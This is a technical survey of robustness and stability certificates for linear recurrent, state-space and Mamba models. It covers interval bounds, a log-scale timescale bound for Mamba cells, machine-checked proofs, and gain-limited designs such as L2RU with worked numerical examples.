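| 3 | 3.1δ | 3.9δ |
| 10 | 7.8δ | 37δ |
| 64 | 12δ | about 19 million δ |

This also happens in ordinary signal processing. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) describes a two-state filter with spectral radius 0.949. In simulations with slightly varying inputs, its output settles near 14, but the interval around it is 117 wide after ten steps and about 10³³ wide after 100.

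One remedy Revol tests is to update the box only every k steps, using the product Aᵏ. If A is stable, Aᵏ eventually becomes so small that the box must converge. In the rotation example k = 2 is enough, because two turns make 90 degrees, which keeps an upright box upright. Two steps of disturbances add 2.27δ, so the limiting half-width w satisfies w = 0.81w + 2.27δ. The solution is 12δ, the exact answer. In Revol's experiments with 10 × 10 and 100 × 100 matrices, this method kept the bounds under control with little extra computation. Affine arithmetic, which tracks how the entries depend on common sources of uncertainty, was more general but took at least hundreds of times as long.

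### The threshold at norm 1

Thapliyal claims that the row-sum norm determines which classifiers can be certified. According to the paper, if the norm exceeds 1, the box grows exponentially and no method can certify long inputs. The rotation is a counterexample to the claim that no method can, since its norm is 1.27 but its true range stays within 12δ however long the input is.

The first part is also false. The matrix from the introduction with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) has norm 1.4. With a disturbance of up to δ on each entry, the half-width of the second entry settles at 2δ and the half-width of the first at 20δ, since 0.9 × 20δ + 0.5 × 2δ + δ = 20δ. The matrix's entries are all nonnegative, so the box limits are exact.

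When disturbances act on every entry of the state, the true reachable set stays bounded if and only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. For the box to stay bounded, the spectral radius of |A| must be below 1, and this is also sufficient. The spectral radius of A is at most that of |A|, which is at most the norm, so a norm below 1 guarantees that both sets stay bounded. This condition is easy to impose during training.

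| Matrix | Spectral radius of A | Spectral radius of \|A\| | Row-sum norm | True half-width, first entry | Box half-width, first entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × rotation by 45° | 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 12δ | Unbounded |
| Rows (0.9, 0.5), (0, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 20δ | 20δ |
| Diagonal, 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10δ | 10δ |

Thapliyal reports that certification at δ = 0.001 collapsed once the norm of the trained matrices passed 1, but the theory predicts no sudden change for comments of at most 64 words. Over 64 steps, Thapliyal's bound on the state is 62δ‖B‖∞ for a norm of 0.999, 64δ‖B‖∞ for a norm of 1, and 66δ‖B‖∞ for a norm of 1.001. The bound becomes infinite at a norm of 1 only if the sequence length is unlimited. The collapse may come from other differences between the trained models, such as the size of their scores.

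For the unpenalised model, with norm 1.091, the factor is about 2,900, or 46 times as large as for the penalised model. The certified fractions suggest that, relative to the scores, its box is only about four times as wide as the penalised model's. The certified fraction is 41% for the unpenalised model at δ = 0.0001, and by interpolation the penalised model reaches the same fraction at about δ = 0.00036.

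Two tests with different comment lengths also contradict each other. In one, the certified fraction of the unpenalised model at δ = 0.0001 falls to zero by 32 words, but in the other it is still 42% at 64 words and then levels off. The fraction would not level off if the box kept growing exponentially. It could level off if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1 despite the norm, or if few comments are longer than 64 words.

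The gain from 41% to 59% is therefore real for this certification method, but it may overstate how much more robust the penalised classifier is. The penalty shrinks the absolute values that determine the size of the box, and some comments that the method cannot certify for the unpenalised model may still be safe. Computing the exact half-width for both models would show whether the gain is overstated.

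### Why a diagonal core can still give a loose range

For a diagonal matrix A, the spectral radius of A, the spectral radius of |A| and the row-sum norm all equal the largest |λ|. Interval propagation also gives exact bounds on each entry of the state, because the entries don't mix. This is an advantage over a full matrix, but only for each entry taken separately.

The readout combines the state entries, which are usually correlated because they receive the same inputs. Suppose two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.89 receive the same input, and the score is the first minus the second. A disturbance of up to δ can move the first mode by 10δ and the second by 9.09δ, so the box allows the score to move by 19.09δ. But the score can't move that far, because a single input can't push one mode up and the other down. The exact half-width is the sum of δ(0.9ᵏ − 0.89ᵏ) over all k, which is 10δ − 9.09δ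 = 0.91δ. The box is therefore 21 times too wide, even though the core is diagonal and stable.

Volkova and colleagues also split the response into modes, but only to bound the terms they leave out. In this example, summing the first 100 terms exactly and bounding the remaining terms of each mode separately gives 0.91δ with an error below 0.0004δ.

The rotation example is a single complex mode with λ = 0.9·exp(iπ/4), so a verifier can enclose its state in a disc whose radius shrinks by a tenth at each step, whatever the angle. The resulting bound is 14δ, close to the true 12δ. If the verification software instead stores the real and imaginary parts as two separate intervals, the wrapping effect returns. The box for the resonant LRU mode from earlier, with |λ| = 0.99 and a turn of 18 degrees per step, would then grow by a factor of 1.25 at every step.

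### Adding a nonlinear layer

If the classifier only passes its final score through an increasing function such as tanh, the range remains exact, because the function maps the old endpoints to the new ones. The range is no longer exact when the model combines several outputs after the nonlinearity. Suppose a core outputs y and −y, where y ranges from −1 to 1. The next layer applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds the results. The sum is |y|, which lies between 0 and 1, but each ReLU output has its own interval from 0 to 1, and adding those intervals gives 0 to 2.

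Loose bounds can prevent a verifier from certifying a robust network. In a small ReLU network analysed by Mao and colleagues, the wrong class scores at least 0.3 below the correct class for every allowed input. Interval propagation gives an upper bound that puts the wrong class 0.6 above the correct one, so it cannot certify the network. Computing the exact limits is generally intractable for large ReLU networks, because the verifier may have to consider exponentially many combinations of active and inactive units.

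The formula for the core still gives the exact range of each input to the first ReLU layer at every step. If none of these ranges includes zero, each unit is either always active or always inactive at that step, so the layer acts as a fixed linear map for all allowed inputs. The verifier can then continue with exact sums through the next core. The half-width now depends on the text, because the text determines which units are active. If some ranges include zero, the verifier can use intervals at those units and return to exact sums within the next core. The resulting bound is valid but may be loose.

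Gated layers are harder because they multiply signals. If both signals equal x and the layer also passes x on, the possible pairs (x, x²) lie on a parabola, which no zonotope or other convex shape can follow closely. For x between −1 and 1, any convex shape that contains the curve also contains the point (0, 1), which is 0.62 from the nearest point on the curve, measured by the larger coordinate difference. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* instead covers the curve with many small boxes. Even for a single input number, it needs 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02. In a selective core such as Mamba's, such products occur inside the recurrence, so even one layer has no fixed weights CAᵏB to add up.

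## A certificate for Mamba blocks at every sequence length

In Thapliyal's classifier, fixed weights determine how far a change to one word can move the score. A Mamba block computes its weights from the input, so a verifier has to compare two complete runs, each with its own timescales. Humphries and Midgley do this for models that read an endless stream, such as the updates to a stock exchange's order book. Such a model may run far longer than any of its training sequences, so a limit on how far a small input change can move the state must hold at every length. The control loop in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* needs a similar limit for both the predictor and the real system.

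Humphries and Midgley prove nearly the best possible bound for a single Mamba cell, but the bound they build from it for a whole block is at least 300,000 times the largest change they managed to produce.

### Why the earlier bound grows with length

A Mamba cell's new state is a weighted average of its old state and the equilibrium c_t. The old state has weight a_t = exp(−λΔ_t), and the equilibrium has weight 1 − a_t, called the input weight. Suppose all states and equilibria lie between −M and M, and let a tilde mark quantities from the second run.

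Cao and colleagues measure the change in the timescale by subtraction. If Δ_t and Δ̃_t differ by at most κ at every step, then a_t and ã_t differ by at most λκ. This difference is multiplied by the distance between the old state and the equilibrium, which can be as large as 2M, so each step can add up to 2Mλκ to the gap between the runs. Later steps shrink the gap, but if the timescale can be arbitrarily small, no fixed amount of shrinking is guaranteed. The bound therefore rises by 2Mλκ at every step. With λ = M = 1 and κ = 0.0001, it rises by 0.0002 per step and passes 2 after 10,000 steps. It is then useless, because two numbers between −1 and 1 are never more than 2 apart.

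A floor (a positive lower limit on the timescale) makes the bound level off. In this example, a floor of 0.001 gives a level of about 0.2. But the level is inversely proportional to the floor, so the certified softplus floor of about 10⁻²¹ raises it to 2 × 10¹⁷.

Some of this growth is unavoidable if a verifier is given only the difference between the timescales. One run could have a timescale of 0.0001 and the other almost 0. If both start at 0 and the equilibrium is 1, the first reaches 0.63 after 10,000 steps, while the second is still near 0.

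However, a small input change can't produce such a pair in Mamba. The layer computes Δ as softplus(z), which is almost exactly exp(z) when z is very negative. Raising z by 0.01 therefore increases Δ by about 1%, however small Δ is. This limit on relative change shows up in the ratio of the two timescales but is lost if we keep only their difference.

### The proof on a logarithmic scale

Humphries and Midgley assume that |log Δ_t − log Δ̃_t| ≤ ρ at every step, so that neither timescale is more than e^ρ times the other. With softplus, ρ is at most the change in z. With their bounded map, which keeps Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, ρ is at most 1.15 times the change in z.

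The first step of the proof is what they call the ratio lemma. Write x for λΔ_t. The input weight 1 − exp(−x) is 0 at x = 0 and rises ever more slowly as x grows. Multiplying x by a factor r above 1 therefore multiplies the input weight by at most r, and dividing x by r leaves at least 1/r of it. Either way,

|a_t − ã_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t)

For example, with x = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the weights change by at most 10.5% of the input weight. If x instead rises by 0.01, to 0.0101, they change by 99.5 times the input weight.

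The second step subtracts one run's update from the other's. With e_t = h_t − h̃_t for the difference between the states, rearranging the terms gives

e_t = a_t·e_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c̃_t) + (a_t − ã_t)(h̃_{t−1} − c̃_t)

The first term is what remains of the old difference. The second comes from the changed equilibrium, and if η is the largest such change, it is at most (1 − a_t)η. The third comes from the changed timescale. By the ratio lemma it is at most (1 − a_t)·2M(e^ρ − 1). Together,

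|e_t| ≤ a_t|e_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t)E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

This bound has the same form as the cell's update, since the new gap is at most a weighted average of the old gap and E. Two runs that start from the same state therefore stay within E of each other at every sequence length. No floor is needed, as in the proof that the state stays bounded. If the runs start from different states, the initial gap fades as fast as the cell forgets.

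Cao and colleagues' approach also leads to this bound after one change. They compare two continuous-time systems, but believe they can't do so directly because the inputs switch at different times. Humphries and Midgley stretch each interval of one system's clock to match the other's, so the inputs switch at the same time.

The improvement comes from deriving ρ directly from the change in z, not from the logarithm alone. A verifier who knows only a floor and a limit on the difference can convert them into a value of ρ, but at the floors of the trained model with the bounded map, the resulting bound differs from the old one by less than 2%.

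### How close the bound is to the best possible

If ρ = 0.5, M = 1 and η = 0, the timescales of the two runs may differ by a factor of up to 1.65, but their equilibria are the same. The bound is 2(e^0.5 − 1) ≈ 1.297, compared with the trivial bound of 2.

An example in which the equilibrium alternates between 1 and −1 shows how large the gap can actually become. In the first run, λΔ is 0.082 when the equilibrium is 1 and 0.05 when it is −1. The second run swaps these values. In the first run, about 62% of the input weight falls on 1, so the state hovers around 0.245. In the second, it hovers around −0.245. The gap after each step towards 1 settles at about 0.4895. As the timescales shrink, it approaches 2 tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.4898.

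In general, this construction produces gaps arbitrarily close to η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), so no valid bound that uses only M, η and ρ can be smaller. The timescale term in E is e^ρ + 1 times as large as 2M tanh(ρ/2), a factor that is 2.65 in the example and approaches 2 as ρ approaches 0. Once ρ reaches log 2, about 0.69, E is no better than the trivial bound.

Humphries and Midgley also used gradient ascent to search for larger gaps, over sequences of up to 1,000 steps and values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.6. The search came within 0.01% of the constructed value but never exceeded it. The constructed value is therefore probably the true worst case, though they have not proved it.

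The bound is somewhat worse with the input term of the released Mamba code, because the factor 2 becomes 3 and both M and η grow by the same multiplier as the equilibrium. If λΔ never exceeds 0.1, the bound in the example rises from 1.297 to about 2.05.

### Certificates for two order-book models

A Mamba block normalises its input, projects it, applies a short convolution and a smooth nonlinearity, and computes Δ, B and C from the result. It then runs the cells' recurrence in a scan, reads out the states, multiplies the readout by a gate and applies an output projection. To certify a block, Humphries and Midgley first use interval propagation to enclose every intermediate signal in a box that is valid for all inputs. They then follow a small change through the stages in order, using the cell bound for the scan and, for the other stages, the steepest slope that each box allows.

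The certificate covers changes of up to δ in every entry of the normalised input at every step. The slope is the largest possible change in the output divided by δ, so a slope of 10 means that the output changes by at most 10δ.

They trained two small models on one day of order-book data (about 4.55 million rows) for SPY, a large American index fund. Each model reads 100 updates and predicts the price change over the next 100. It has two Mamba blocks, each with 128 channels and 16 cells per channel. One model uses the bounded map from 0.001 to 0.1, and the other uses softplus. On test data, the bounded model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual price changes, so it had learned some predictive signal.

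The table compares the certificates with ones that use an additive term, like that of Cao and colleagues, in every cell.

| Model and block | Slope with the new bound | Additive, 5,000 steps, no floor | Additive, unlimited length, certified floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, first | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 216 million |
| Bounded, second | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion | 137 million |
| Softplus, first | 18.5 million | 359 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
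| Softplus, second | 14.6 million | 287 billion | 4.1 × 10²² |

In the bounded model, the additive certificate is tighter only for the first 8 steps. How soon it becomes looser depends on how fast the cells decay. In a single cell, this happens after about 39 steps with λ = 1, but after about 3 with λ = 17, roughly the fastest rate in the trained model. With softplus, the additive certificate is looser at every length. The certified floors, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ in the first block and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the second, make almost no difference within 5,000 steps.

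The new certificate's advantage is smaller if a designer can accept a bounded timescale. With its floor, the additive certificate levels off at 22 to 23 times the new one. The additive method combines the largest change in Δ, found near the top of the range, with the slowest decay, found at the bottom. The ratio therefore depends mainly on the width of the range, and for this range it can't exceed 25.8 in any cell.

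All of these slopes are far too large to be useful. A slope of 9.3 million allows a change of one millionth in the normalised input to move an output by about 9.

### Where the certificate loses precision

To test how sensitive the blocks are, Humphries and Midgley used gradients to search for the most harmful input changes on four stretches of test data, at lengths from 10 to 5,000 steps. For changes of one millionth, the certificates were between 306,000 and 3.2 million times as large as the slopes these attacks found, which puts those slopes between roughly 2 and 60. Attacks can miss the worst case, so the true maximum slope could be higher.

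The attacks support a bound that doesn't grow with length. Between 10 and 5,000 steps, the slope measured in the attacks rose 1.4- to 7.3-fold, while the additive bound without a floor rose at least 445-fold. Some of the slope's rise occurs because a longer sequence has more positions where a large change can appear. At the last position alone, the slope rose at most 2.3-fold.

Humphries and Midgley also compared the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random disturbances produced there. These are the results for the first block of the bounded model:

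| After this stage | Certified change ÷ largest random change | Factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the scan | 8.2 | |
| Input weights B | 134 | 16 |
| Equilibrium | 537 | 4 |
| State, after the scan | 15,400 | 29 |
| Readout | 324,000 | 21 |
| Output, after the gate and output projection | 46.5 million | 144 |

Random disturbances rarely come close to the worst case, so the ratios exaggerate the slack. The last ratio is larger than any of the ratios to the attacks. The ranking of the stages is more informative. In all four blocks, the gate and output projection together added the largest factor, between 98 and 147. The scan added a factor of 18 to 39, and the readout a factor of 14 to 29.

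The reason is how the certificate treats the gate and the output projection. The gate multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, and the certificate combines the largest readout its box allows with the gate's steepest slope, as if both occurred at the same moment. The output projection then adds up 128 channels, and the certificate bounds the sum as if they all reached their worst case together, with the least favourable signs. Even a perfect bound on the core would not remove this loss.

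The scan itself adds far more than a factor of 2, although the cell bound is nearly the best possible when only M, η and ρ are known. The bound's worst case requires an equilibrium that swings between M and −M in step with changes in the timescale. A trained block computes the equilibrium and the timescale from the same input, and there may be no input that produces this pattern.

Most of the slack disappears when the input is known. Humphries and Midgley also computed a bound around each stretch of test data, using the signals that occurred instead of the boxes. In the scan, they replaced 2M with the actual distance between state and equilibrium. For input changes of up to 0.0001, this local bound was at most 12.7 times the slope found by the attacks. Leaving out the logarithmic scale changes the local bound by at most 0.034%, because a limit on the ratio of Δ and a limit on its difference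 are nearly interchangeable once Δ is known.

The new theorem therefore matters only for certificates that hold for every input, and those are still too loose to use. The two kinds of certificate differ by a factor of at least 24,000 in these Mamba blocks, although they coincide in Thapliyal's classifier because the half-width of its score range is the same for every comment of a given length. A verifier can check a recorded run fairly precisely, but a world model that plans ahead will produce states that nobody has recorded.

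Chaining the blocks would loosen the bound further. Each certificate starts from the normalised input of one block, so connecting two blocks also requires a bound on the normalisation between them. In the bounded model, normalisation amplifies a small change by a factor of at most 3.9 at the inputs in the data. When all the entries of the input are equal, the factor can reach about 653, because normalisation then divides by a standard deviation that is almost zero. A certificate for every input has to allow for this case, and multiplying 653 by the slopes of the two blocks gives a combined bound of about 4 × 10¹⁶.

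### What a proof assistant has checked

Humphries and Midgley used Isabelle to check the boundedness proof, the formula for one step of the cell, and two facts about layer normalisation. The first is that, before the trained scaling and shift, every entry of a normalised vector of width d is below √(d − 1) in absolute value, which is about 7.9 for their models of width 64. The second concerns the largest value that a linear map can give after normalisation.

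They did not use Isabelle for the ratio lemma, the bound E or the construction that shows how close E is to the best possible bound. The ratio lemma and the bound E have short proofs that a reader can check by hand. They also tested, but did not verify, the Python program that computes M from a trained model's weights. This is a bigger gap, because a mistake in the program would invalidate the certificate even if every theorem is correct.

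*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of machine-checked proofs. It describes a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. Its *State-space model proofs* establish two properties of S4 and Mamba layers.

Mamba is fast because it can compute its recurrence in parallel. TorchLean's *Selective scan specs* explain that every step of the recurrence has the form h → ah + b, and that two consecutive steps combine into a single step of the same form. For example, 0.9h + 1 followed by 0.5h + 2 is 0.45h + 2.5. Combining steps is associative, so a computer can process separate stretches of a sequence at the same time and join them later. TorchLean contains a proof that this gives the same result as running the recurrence from left to right.

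The other property is causality, which means that adding items to the end of a sequence cannot change the outputs already produced. TorchLean's *Causality of S4/Mamba-style recurrent blocks* has one theorem for a diagonal S4 layer, one for a simplified Mamba block and two for a full selective block. The full block is harder because its convolution also stores the most recent inputs.

These theorems rule out programming errors, such as a model that sees future data during training, but they don't limit the size of the state or its sensitivity. For example, the unstable recurrence h′ = 2h + u has both properties they prove. TorchLean's *Classical ML Proofs* presents the theorems as components for later proofs and does not claim full verification of any model.

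The Isabelle and Lean results also concern different recurrences. Humphries and Midgley checked boundedness for the exact cell, while TorchLean's *Mamba-style selective state-space blocks* define the version in the released code, with the input term Δ·B·u. Neither project has a machine-checked bound on the state of the released version. Neither set of proofs covers the fast GPU programs that run these models. George and colleagues assume that such a program agrees with its Lean definition, and they support this assumption with tests.

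The bound E also leaves out rounding error, since it holds for exact real numbers and the models run in 32-bit arithmetic. In the bounded model, the slowest cells can accumulate about 1,100 times the rounding error of a single step, or up to 0.0002M. For input changes of one millionth, the combined rounding errors of the two runs can exceed the certified change in the state in 49% of the cells in one block and 61% in the other. A valid certificate for the running program would need an extra term for these errors. In the softplus model, some values of a_t allowed by the boxes round to exactly 1, and then the theorem doesn't apply to the computed scan. Humphries and Midgley also calculated the certificates in ordinary rounded arithmetic, without rounding each result in the safe direction.

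TorchLean includes a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean, which could in principle close part of this gap, but it is very slow. In a test that searched for a provably stable controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with Lean's exact model of rounding.

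## Gain bounds by construction: L2RU, nonlinear recurrent networks and transformers

Humphries and Midgley computed their certificates after training and got slopes in the millions. A designer can instead choose the limit first and build the network so that no setting of its weights can exceed it. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) does this for stacks of linear cores. Some nonlinear recurrent networks can have the same kind of guarantee, but they take longer to run and train. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no such limit unless its inputs are bounded.

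### The bounded real lemma

Massai and colleagues measure a sequence by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L2 gain is the largest ratio of output norm to input norm when the state starts at zero. For a linear core, this gain equals the peak of the frequency response, which is 10 for x′ = 0.9x + u and 100 for the resonant LRU mode.

The bounded real lemma turns this gain into an energy balance. A stable linear core has a gain below γ exactly when there is a positive definite matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx satisfies

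V(x′) − V(x) + |y|² < γ²|u|²

at every step, unless x and u are both zero. V acts as stored energy. It starts at zero and never becomes negative, so adding up the steps shows that the total output energy stays below γ² times the total input energy.

For x′ = 0.9x + u with output y = x, take V = 10x² and γ = 10. The left side minus the right side is then −0.9(x − 10u)², which is never positive, so the gain is at most 10. The difference is zero only if x = 10u, which is the fixed point for a constant input. A constant input is therefore the worst case. (The strict inequality in the lemma needs a γ slightly above 10.)

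With many states, the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint that standard solvers handle well. Minimising γ subject to this inequality gives the exact gain of a trained core. Keeping the gain below a limit during training is harder, because a gradient step can move the weights outside the allowed set.

### A formula that cannot break the limit

L2RU solves this with a free parametrisation, a formula that turns unrestricted trainable numbers into matrices that satisfy the inequality. For example, a core with one state can have a = exp(−exp(ν)), b = 1 and output weight c = γ(1 − a)·tanh(w). Its gain is |c|/(1 − a) = γ|tanh(w)|, which is below γ for all values of ν and w. The formula is also complete, because it can produce every core with b = 1, a between 0 and 1 and a gain below γ.

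Massai and colleagues give two formulas for larger cores. The first produces a dense matrix A and is complete, except for a negligible set, for cores with equally many inputs, states and outputs. The encoder and decoder around the core can still have any dimensions. The second keeps the LRU's diagonal matrix and its formula for the eigenvalues. It fixes a diagonal P and shrinks the other trained weights until the inequality holds.

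A diagonal P can give a gain limit far above the true gain. In the earlier example, the output is the difference between two modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.89 that receive the same input. The gain of this core is 0.91, but the smallest limit that any diagonal P can certify is about 10.5, because a diagonal P has no cross terms to account for the cancellation between the modes. If the designer chooses γ = 1, the diagonal formula cannot produce this core.

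The experiments show the same loss. Massai and colleagues trained the dense and diagonal cores, without any nonlinear layers, to imitate a linear system with eight states and a gain of 3. They tried nine gain limits from 1 to 12, and no learned gain exceeded its limit. The dense core was more accurate at every limit and recovered the gain of 3 once the limit was somewhat above 3. With the limit at exactly 3, its gain stayed slightly too low because the formula becomes numerically delicate near the boundary. The diagonal core's gain remained well below 3 even when the limit was far higher.

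Memory depends on initialization. The recommended initialization for the dense formula places all eigenvalues at the same distance from zero, while the diagonal formula can set each one separately. On targets with slow decay, random initialization was much worse for the dense core than for the diagonal one. With the recommended initialization, the dense core was generally more accurate than the diagonal one.

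### From one core to a whole network

Each L2RU layer adds the output of its nonlinear branch to its own input. If the core has gain γᵢ and the nonlinear function has a slope of at most ζᵢ, the layer's gain is at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ. The bounds of successive layers multiply. With a core gain of 2 and a slope of 0.5, each layer's bound is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the bound for three layers is 8. L2RU scales the decoder so that the network meets the chosen limit. For a limit of 1 and an encoder of norm 1, the decoder's norm is 1/8. The same product also bounds the gap between two runs, because a linear core maps the difference between two inputs to the difference between their outputs.

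The product of the layers' bounds can be far larger than the true gain. If a residual layer's branch computes −0.5 times its input, the layer halves the signal, but its bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Three such layers have a true gain of 0.125 and a bound of 3.375.

Scaling the decoder also doesn't help every model. In a classifier like Thapliyal's, it would shrink the scores and their margins by the same factor, so no additional comment would become certifiable. Scaling does help in a controller, where the output is a force or a speed, because a smaller gain limits how strongly the controller reacts.

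Massai and colleagues tested complete three-layer networks on the Cascaded Tanks benchmark, in which a model predicts the water level in a system of two tanks that can overflow.

| Core | Trainable parameters | Test error (root mean square) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,358 | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 83 s |
| Diagonal | 1,385 | 0.430 ± 0.140 | 13 s |

These errors would rank about 6th and 16th among the benchmark's entries at the time. The dense core takes longer because a computer has to step through its recurrence in order, while a diagonal core allows parallel computation over the sequence. The diagonal core's speed advantage grows with sequence length and is smaller when the core has many states.

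The tank test gives little evidence of how much a tight gain limit would hurt performance, because the gain was learned during training rather than fixed in advance. Massai and colleagues also did not train an ordinary LRU for comparison. The layers used gated units, whose slope has no global limit, so the bound on the gap between two runs is not guaranteed.

### The small-gain theorem

A gain limit is most useful when a network is part of a loop. Suppose a plant (the system under control) has a gain of 1.5 and its controller has a gain of 0.5. A disturbance that travels once around the loop returns at most 0.75 times as large. All the echoes together add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times the original, so the loop is stable. The small-gain theorem generalises this: if the product of the two gains is below 1, the loop is stable, even if both systems are nonlinear. (The equations of the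 loop must also have a unique solution.)

With a plant gain of 2.5, the product is 1.25 and the test fails, but the loop may still be stable. For example, the plant x′ = 0.6x + u has a gain of 2.5. With the controller u = −0.5x, the loop becomes x′ = 0.1x, which settles almost at once. With u = 0.5x, it becomes x′ = 1.1x, which is unstable. Both controllers have a gain of 0.5, so a test that uses only the gains has to reject both in order to exclude the unstable one.

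In *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) use L2RU as the controller. If the plant's gain is at most γ̂, they set the limit on the controller's gain just below 1/γ̂. The loop is then stable at every step of training, so they can choose the training objective with a focus on performance.

In simulation, a trained central controller steered four wheeled robots to their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. The plant's reported gain is 18.573, and limiting the controller's gain to about 0.054 caused no visible loss in performance. The theorem guarantees only stability. The robots avoided collisions because training penalised collisions, so one is still possible from an untested starting position.

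The plant's gain is also the weakest part of this argument. In the robot model as printed, a brief push moves the robot permanently, so an input with finite energy produces positions whose squares sum to infinity. This model therefore has no finite gain from speed commands to position. The figure of 18.573 would have to belong to a robot with some inner control loop that brings it back. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that simulations of a nonlinear plant typically give only lower estimates of its gain, while the theorem needs an upper bound. If the plant model is itself an L2RU or an LRU, its weights give an upper bound, but that bound applies to the model and not to the real plant.

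### How much a small-gain test gives away

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on loops that contain a feedforward network. Their most realistic example is a spacecraft docking with another. A standard linear controller and a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units together command the thrusters, whose strength may be off by up to 5%. They ask how much a disturbance in thrust can change the spacecraft's position and velocity.

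The most precise method searches for one energy function that accounts for the plant and every unit of the network, and it gave a gain bound of 1.15. Small-gain tests, which reduce the network to a single number, gave bounds between 1.79 and 2.10, depending on how they estimated that number. A compromise that keeps part of the connection between plant and network gave 1.23.

The precise method can run out of memory on deep networks. On artificial examples with 50 units per layer, it worked for 60 layers but not for 80 on a laptop with 16 GB. The compromise still produced a bound at 5,000 layers. In one example, its bound was 7.72, against 10.29 for the best small-gain test. If the compromise finds no certificate, it returns "unknown", because one may still exist.

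### Nonlinear recurrent networks with the same guarantee

Nonlinear recurrent networks can have gain bounds too. One example is the cell x′ = tanh(0.8x + u). The slope of tanh is at most 1, so after each step the gap between the states of two runs is at most 0.8 times the old gap plus the difference in input. The gain from input changes to state changes is therefore at most 5, as for the linear core x′ = 0.8x + u.

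Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend this reasoning to large networks. They write the network as a linear system connected in a loop with tanh, ReLU or similar units. For any two runs, a unit's output difference has the same sign as its input difference and is at most a fixed multiple of it. They add this fact to the energy balance, with a positive weight for each unit. The allowed settings then form a convex set, so the average of any two is also allowed. Training can search for the network weights and the certificate together.

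This set contains every stable linear core or, if the gain limit is fixed, every linear core with a gain below that limit. Linear recurrences are therefore a special case of what this method can certify.

Revay and colleagues trained such networks to predict the motion of four masses connected by nonlinear springs and dampers. On forces like those in training, the robust network without a prescribed gain limit was about as accurate as an LSTM and much less sensitive to the worst input changes a gradient search found. On larger and smaller forces, its accuracy declined much more slowly, and it had the lowest errors of all the models compared. For the networks with a prescribed limit, the largest sensitivity the search found was quite close to that limit, especially when the limit was 3, so the guarantee was not far from the best possible, in contrast to the factors of 306,000 and more for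 Mamba blocks.

However, the simulated springs and dampers form a system that forgets its starting position, so the constraint fits the data. A network in this set could not learn a system with several resting states. Training was also slower, at 37.6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 18.7 for the LSTM and 10.1 for an ordinary recurrent network.

Recurrent equilibrium networks are a later design with such guarantees built in. According to Zakwan and colleagues, they are flexible but slow, because they cannot process the steps of a sequence in parallel and generally must solve an equation at every step. There is little direct evidence on how they compare with L2RU. Massai and colleagues report that, in earlier work on three connected tanks, their dense core's training time was competitive with that of other gain-limited recurrent networks.

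### Why the eigenvalues are not enough

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, give a simple test for networks of the form x′ = f(Ax + Bu). When every unit is nonlinear with a slope of at most 1, a network passes if some diagonal matrix P with positive diagonal entries makes AᵀPA − P negative definite. The effect of its starting state then dies out, and a bounded change in the inputs causes a bounded change in the state. D'Amico and colleagues prove that this test accepts more networks than several earlier ones.

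A linear core needs the same inequality, but its P need not be diagonal. The restriction to a diagonal P has a good reason, but it excludes some stable linear cores. For example, let A have rows (1.5, −1) and (1, −0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the effects of past inputs fade quickly in a linear core with this matrix. The matrix still fails the diagonal test, because the first diagonal entry of AᵀPA is 2.25p₁ + p₂, which is always larger than p₁.

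The tanh network with this matrix fails to forget its initial state. If the inputs to its two units stay at 1 and 10, the second unit saturates at almost 1 and no longer responds to the first. The first unit then follows x′ = tanh(1.5x), which can rest near 0.86 or near −0.86. In the linear core, feedback from the second entry keeps the first one stable, but saturation cuts that feedback in the tanh network.

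Gated networks such as the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit need further conditions because their gates depend on the state. Consider the cell x′ = zx + (1 − z)c, where c comes from the input and z = 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). In a Mamba cell, z would depend only on the input, and the gap between two runs would shrink by the factor z. Here a gap in x also changes z, which adds wz(1 − z)(x − c) to that factor. If x and c lie between −1 and 1, the total is at most 0.86 for w = 0.5, so the cell contracts. For w = 1 it can reach 1.12, so two nearby runs can move apart for a step. Every state still converges to c if c stays constant, so failing a one-step condition, like failing the small-gain test, does not show that the cell is unstable. D'Amico and colleagues note that earlier conditions for gated recurrent units guarantee only weaker forms of stability, which do not account for changing inputs.

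### Checking a trained recurrent network

A verifier can also examine a finished network that has no built-in limit. One approach tracks the set of possible states step by step, representing it as a star set. A star set consists of a center and a list of directions, with linear constraints on how far the state may lie along them. A linear map turns one star set exactly into another. A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative splits the set in two, so exact tracking can require a great deal of computation. Ten such units at each of 20 steps could produce up to 2²⁰⁰ pieces. Practical tools avoid this by enclosing the pieces in a single larger set, which loses precision. A purely linear core causes no splits. With or without splits, the result holds only for the number of steps the verifier has followed.

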